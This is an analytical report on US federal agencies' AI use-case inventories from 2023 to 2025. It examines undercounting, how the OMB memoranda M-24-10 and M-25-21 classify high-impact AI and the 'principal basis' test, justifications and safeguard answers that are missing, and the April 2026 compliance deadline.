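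The case that the lists still undercount is at least as strong. Brookings notes that some offices are unsure what to report, and that the inventories leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. This could be a serious gap, since DOGE promised to use "modern technology" against waste and fraud. Das and colleagues also cite a review that found nearly half of agencies' plans for complying with OMB's 2024 memorandum did not explain how the agency would make its inventory comprehensive.

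Increases that come from better reporting are evidence that earlier totals were too low. If NASA's use barely changed in 2025, most of the projects it added were probably already under way in 2024 but not public. Some may have been legally exempt from reporting that year, but they were still federal AI. The 2025 total probably has similar omissions, which will become public only if agencies or OMB widen their reporting again.

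Inventories can also omit uses. The first version of the Justice Department's 2023 inventory did not mention Amazon Rekognition, a commercial tool that analyzes images and video and can compare faces. FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that a later update added an FBI project, then in its "initiation" phase, to customize the tool to find nudity, weapons and explosives in images and videos. Neither the department nor Amazon would say whether the FBI had access to facial recognition. Amazon denied that it had relaxed its 2020 moratorium on police use of face comparison in criminal investigations.

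FedScoop found that the project was not in the 2024 inventory. The FBI may have dropped it, renamed it or withheld it. The department said it had combined some entries for commercial tools that several components used for the same purpose, and had withheld some sensitive law enforcement information. The 2024 rule on keeping retired uses in the inventory would have applied if the FBI had used the tool and then stopped, but was less clear on whether it covered a project that ended before anyone used it.

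The Justice Department's 2025 inventory lists Rekognition again, this time under the US Marshals Service instead of the FBI. The Marshals were considering using it to find duplicate prisoner records, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. This entry adds one use of AI to the 2025 total. The inventories from 2023 to 2025 contain no explanation of what happened to the FBI's project.

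## How high-impact uses are classified and disclosed

An entry's risk label determines how much an agency must disclose about it. The risk categories come from OMB rather than section 7225. In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the memorandum known as M-24-10, OMB created two categories, rights-impacting AI (such as a model that decides who gets a benefit) and safety-impacting AI (such as software that controls a dam). In April 2025, M-25-21 replaced both with a single category, high-impact AI. Under either memorandum, an agency must apply the minimum risk management practices to these uses or stop using the AI, unless it has a waiver or exemption.

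### What changed between the two memoranda

In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared M-24-10 with M-25-21 and found more continuity than change. Friedler contributed to M-24-10 while working at the White House, but the texts support the finding. M-25-21 keeps the requirements for testing, impact assessment, monitoring, operator training and appeals, though the rules for deciding which uses must meet them changed more.

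| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Test in the definition | AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision or, for safety, directly produces an action | AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action |
| Purposes on the presumed list | 14 for safety, 14 for rights | 15 |
| When the presumption applies | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI is "a principal basis" for the decision or action |
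| Who can set the presumption aside | Only the chief AI officer, after a risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| When OMB learns of it | Within 30 days | On request |
| Extensions | Up to one year, from OMB | None |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |

The new list leaves out some sensitive purposes. Friedler and Selbst point to election systems and to education, where M-24-10 had covered tools that detect cheating or influence admissions. OMB also removed emotion detection, copying a person's voice without consent, and recommendations about child custody. It added reassigning workers to new tasks or teams. Neither list is exhaustive, and the definition of high-impact AI still covers access to education. An agency must therefore still assess an admissions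 tool, but no longer presumes it is high-impact.

OMB no longer requires agencies to notify people when the use of AI leads to a decision against them, or to let them opt out in favor of a human. Friedler and Selbst read this as a shift from individual rights toward managing risk in general. OMB also dropped the specific requirement to test whether a model performs worse for some demographic groups, although impact assessments must still address unlawful discrimination.

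The grounds for a waiver stayed the same. A chief AI officer may grant one if a safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or seriously impede critical operations, but may not delegate the decision. Setting aside the presumption became easier, because a lower official can now do it and agencies no longer have to give OMB their reasons. The table of deadlines in M-25-21 conflicts with the main text by calling for regular reports to OMB on these decisions. Agencies must still publish a summary of each decision.

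### The "principal basis" test

M-25-21 kept the final test for classifying a use much the same as in M-24-10 but narrowed the presumption. Both definitions in M-24-10 already included "a principal basis," and OMB told agencies to apply that test when they assessed a use. M-24-10 used "control or significantly influence" only to decide when to presume that a listed use met the definition. Brookings describes the change as a move from uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes to uses that are "the principal basis" for them, but this compares the presumption in M-24-10 with the definition in M-25-21.

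Suppose an agency uses a model to rank benefit claims by their likelihood of fraud, and its staff investigate the highest-ranked claims. Under M-24-10, the agency had to treat the model as rights-impacting unless its chief AI officer found otherwise, because the ranking significantly influenced who was investigated. Under M-25-21, the model is presumed high-impact only if the ranking is a principal basis for the decision, which is most of what the agency has to determine to classify the use. An agency that considers the ranking a minor factor can therefore conclude that the presumption doesn't apply, without having to rebut it.

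OMB is inconsistent on this point, however, because M-25-21 elsewhere presumes that every use in the listed categories is high-impact. Agencies seem to have followed this broader reading, because many labeled a use as presumed high-impact but not actually high-impact on the ground that it was not a principal basis for a decision. Under the narrower reading, the presumption would not have applied to those uses.

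OMB's test requires an output to be "a" principal basis for a decision, and a decision can have several. A score that a caseworker weighs equally with an interview could therefore meet the test, but it would probably fail if the wording were "the" principal basis. Human review does not determine whether a use is high-impact, since M-25-21 allows that classification with or without human oversight.

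Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the test is "extremely narrow". Friedler said it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole, because AI often informs a person's decision and it is hard to tell how much that person relied on it. She thinks it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Her criticism also applies to M-24-10, since its definitions used the same test.

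Friedler's question is easier to answer, but as a test it would cover far more uses. A search tool that finds an old case file is part of a decision, and so is software that summarizes a letter. Every high-impact use needs testing, an impact assessment and a reviewer from outside the development team. OMB argues that such work should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk", and an agency that had to do it for hundreds of minor tools would probably do much of it badly. The presumption in M-24-10 seems a better compromise, because it made agencies explain why an influential tool did not qualify but did not require safeguards for every tool involved in a decision.

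### How many uses carry the label

In the 2025 inventory, agencies had to answer the questions about safeguards only for deployed high-impact uses. If an agency labeled a use presumed high-impact but not high-impact, it had to give a written justification instead. Uses labeled simply "not high-impact" required neither the answers nor a justification.

According to Brookings, agencies reported 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses in 2024 (16.5% of the inventory) and 445 high-impact uses in 2025 (12.3%). Veterans Affairs reported the most in 2025. FedScoop counted another 110 uses that agencies had presumed high-impact but judged not to be.

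The lower share of high-impact uses is weak evidence that agencies became more lenient. Part of the growth in the total came from NASA's newly reported research, and NASA told FedScoop that it has only one high-impact use. Without NASA in either year, the share fell from about 16.6% to 13.9%, so NASA accounts for over a third of the drop. Health and Human Services' low number of high-impact uses is harder to explain, given its public health mission.

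### What happened to the riskier uses of 2024

A better way to look for leniency is to follow individual uses from 2024 to 2025, using the 1,332 pairs of entries that Das and colleagues linked. When simple rules for comparing titles did not settle a match, an algorithm proposed candidates and one of the researchers reviewed the strongest. For example, the reviewer accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same use, but rejected a match between "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool".

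Of these matched uses, agencies had classified 272 as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025, they labeled 228 of them high-impact (84%), 16 presumed high-impact but determined not to be, and 28 not high-impact. Brookings matched entries by agency and name and found fewer pairs, but a similar share kept an equivalent label (175 of 207, or 85%).

The largest changes in classification, in which 28 uses left the category entirely, had the least explanation. Agencies did not have to justify these changes, and 18 had no justification, including all of those from Veterans Affairs. It is less clear how many uses moved in the other direction. Brookings found eight that gained the high-impact label. Das and colleagues found that 902 of 1,045 lower-risk uses became "not high-impact", which leaves up to 143 that may have moved up or lacked a label.

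Even the required justifications often said little about the particular use. Agencies supplied 109 justifications for the 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but then judged not to be, and only 69 of the texts were distinct. All 32 from the Justice Department used the same sentence, which restated the definition of high-impact and asserted that the use did not meet it. One of the 32 was for LexisNexis Accurint, which the department moved out of the rights-impacting category even though it described the tool's outputs identically in both years. The department had left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024, and after the move it no longer had to answer it.

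Other justifications were more specific but not always relevant. Homeland Security wrote that analysts could use one tool's matches only as investigative leads, which addresses how much a decision depends on them. It also wrote that facial matching at airline check-in was optional for travelers, but the definition does not exempt voluntary services. The Energy Department wrote that some uses were still in development and that it had not determined their impact. That is only a reason to postpone a decision, and M-25-21 applies the presumption to expected uses as well as current ones.

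Agencies also classified similar uses differently. PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs labeled it high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons, which runs the federal prisons, did not. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported the same output for two groups of scanners but labeled only one group high-impact, although it had classified both as rights- and safety-impacting the year before.

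### Answers that disappeared

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. According to Das and colleagues, agencies left the question on potential impacts blank for 102 of these uses, or 44.9%, and 94 of those blanks came from Veterans Affairs. Agencies reported established training for the people who operate the AI for only 18.1% of uses. The Justice Department answered that training was in progress for all its entries, and Veterans Affairs left the question blank for all of its own.

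Some of these answers had been public a year earlier. Only 26 of the matched uses had to report on an impact assessment in both years, and nine of them had an answer in 2024 but a blank in 2025. For each of the questions on independent review, monitoring and appeals, nine answers given in 2024 were also missing in 2025.

In its 2024 inventory, the Department of Veterans Affairs listed the patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, a set of statistical models that sorts patients by risk. It also named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as features of the models. In 2025, the department left the questions about data and demographic features blank, though nothing in the inventory indicates that the models had changed.

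An inventory entry can also lose information when an agency rewrites its answers. Homeland Security's Hurricane Score estimates how likely an immigrant under supervision is to abscond. In its 2024 entry, the department named false positives and bias as risks and said it addressed both through error analysis and monitoring. In 2025, it mentioned only false positives and described the score "as one of many factors" in managing a case. It also removed country of origin from the list of demographic features. The department did acknowledge that an inaccurate score could lead to requirements that were too strict or too lenient.

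Homeland Security's answer about appeals for Hurricane Score changed most. In 2024, the department reported an established process for contesting an outcome, but in 2025 it said the law precluded an appeal. It explained none of its revisions, so readers cannot tell whether it changed the model, changed its procedures or corrected a mistake. The department retired Hurricane Score and three other uses in July 2026, so the entry can be dropped after one more inventory.

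### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies published their 2025 inventories before the safeguards were required. M-25-21 gave them until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for each high-impact use or end that use. Some of the missing answers therefore probably reflect unfinished work, although M-24-10 had required many of the same safeguards by December 2024.

Veterans Affairs made the most visible progress. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the department had filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. The department moved four others to pre-deployment or retired them, so the requirements no longer applied. It had previously left the question on impacts blank for 94 uses, the same total, which suggests that it dealt with every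 one.

This makes the Brookings figure out of date. If the answers from Veterans Affairs are complete and no other agency's changed, the share of deployed high-impact uses with missing information would fall from more than 85% to about 45%. The version of OMB's consolidated inventory that Das and colleagues used still had the blanks. Completed fields may also contain very little information. For many uses, the Justice Department answered each question about safeguards by writing that the person responsible had relied on the department's AI governance practices.

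Other agencies met the deadline partly by reclassifying uses as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this for two deployed uses of Microsoft Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These changes may well be right, since office assistants and records systems rarely determine anyone's rights. But an agency that reclassifies a use just as the safeguards fall due should explain why.

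A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's updated inventory listed the monitoring plan as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. One of the few waivers in use exempted an Energy Department document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. The department had labeled that tool not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

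The departments of Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice and Transportation had neither posted updates nor answered FedScoop's questions by the time of its report. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. The department was operating under a partial shutdown at the time, but it had known the deadline for a year.

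### Two tests of the boundary

Whether a use counts as high-impact can depend on who applies the test. The Small Business Administration's inspector general believes the agency's unlisted pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans is high-impact, but agency managers said it did not qualify, FedScoop reported. The pilot appears to be the one for which the agency signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir, a data analysis company, in January 2026.

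The inspector general seems to have the stronger case. M-25-21 lists detecting fraudulent use of government services among the purposes it presumes to be high-impact. Opening an investigation itself has consequences for a borrower, and the flag may be the main reason for opening one. This weakens the argument the managers could make, that a flag only prompts a person to look at a loan and any penalty is based on evidence found later. Under M-24-10, the agency would probably have had to presume that the model was rights-impacting, because it significantly influences which loans come under suspicion.

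Pilot status would not have excused the agency from listing the project. The exemption for pilots covers only the minimum practices, and a pilot must be limited in scale and certified by the chief AI officer to qualify. In July, the agency said it was expanding its work with Palantir to identify, investigate and help prosecute fraud, which would make it harder to argue that the project was limited in scale.

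Hiring tools, the subject of an August 2026 memo from the Office of Personnel Management, raise a similar problem. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening and hiring for federal jobs among the purposes it presumes to be high-impact. Software that drafts a job advertisement would normally fall outside the category because it makes no decision about an applicant. But if software ranks 500 résumés and a manager reads only the top 20, the ranking is the principal basis for rejecting the other 480, even though the manager chooses whom to hire.

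Homeland Security classified its AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool as high-impact. Asked about the tool's potential effects, the department said it would identify them during the impact assessment. The tool was already deployed. M-25-21 requires agencies to complete that assessment before deployment, although they had until April 2026 to make existing tools comply.
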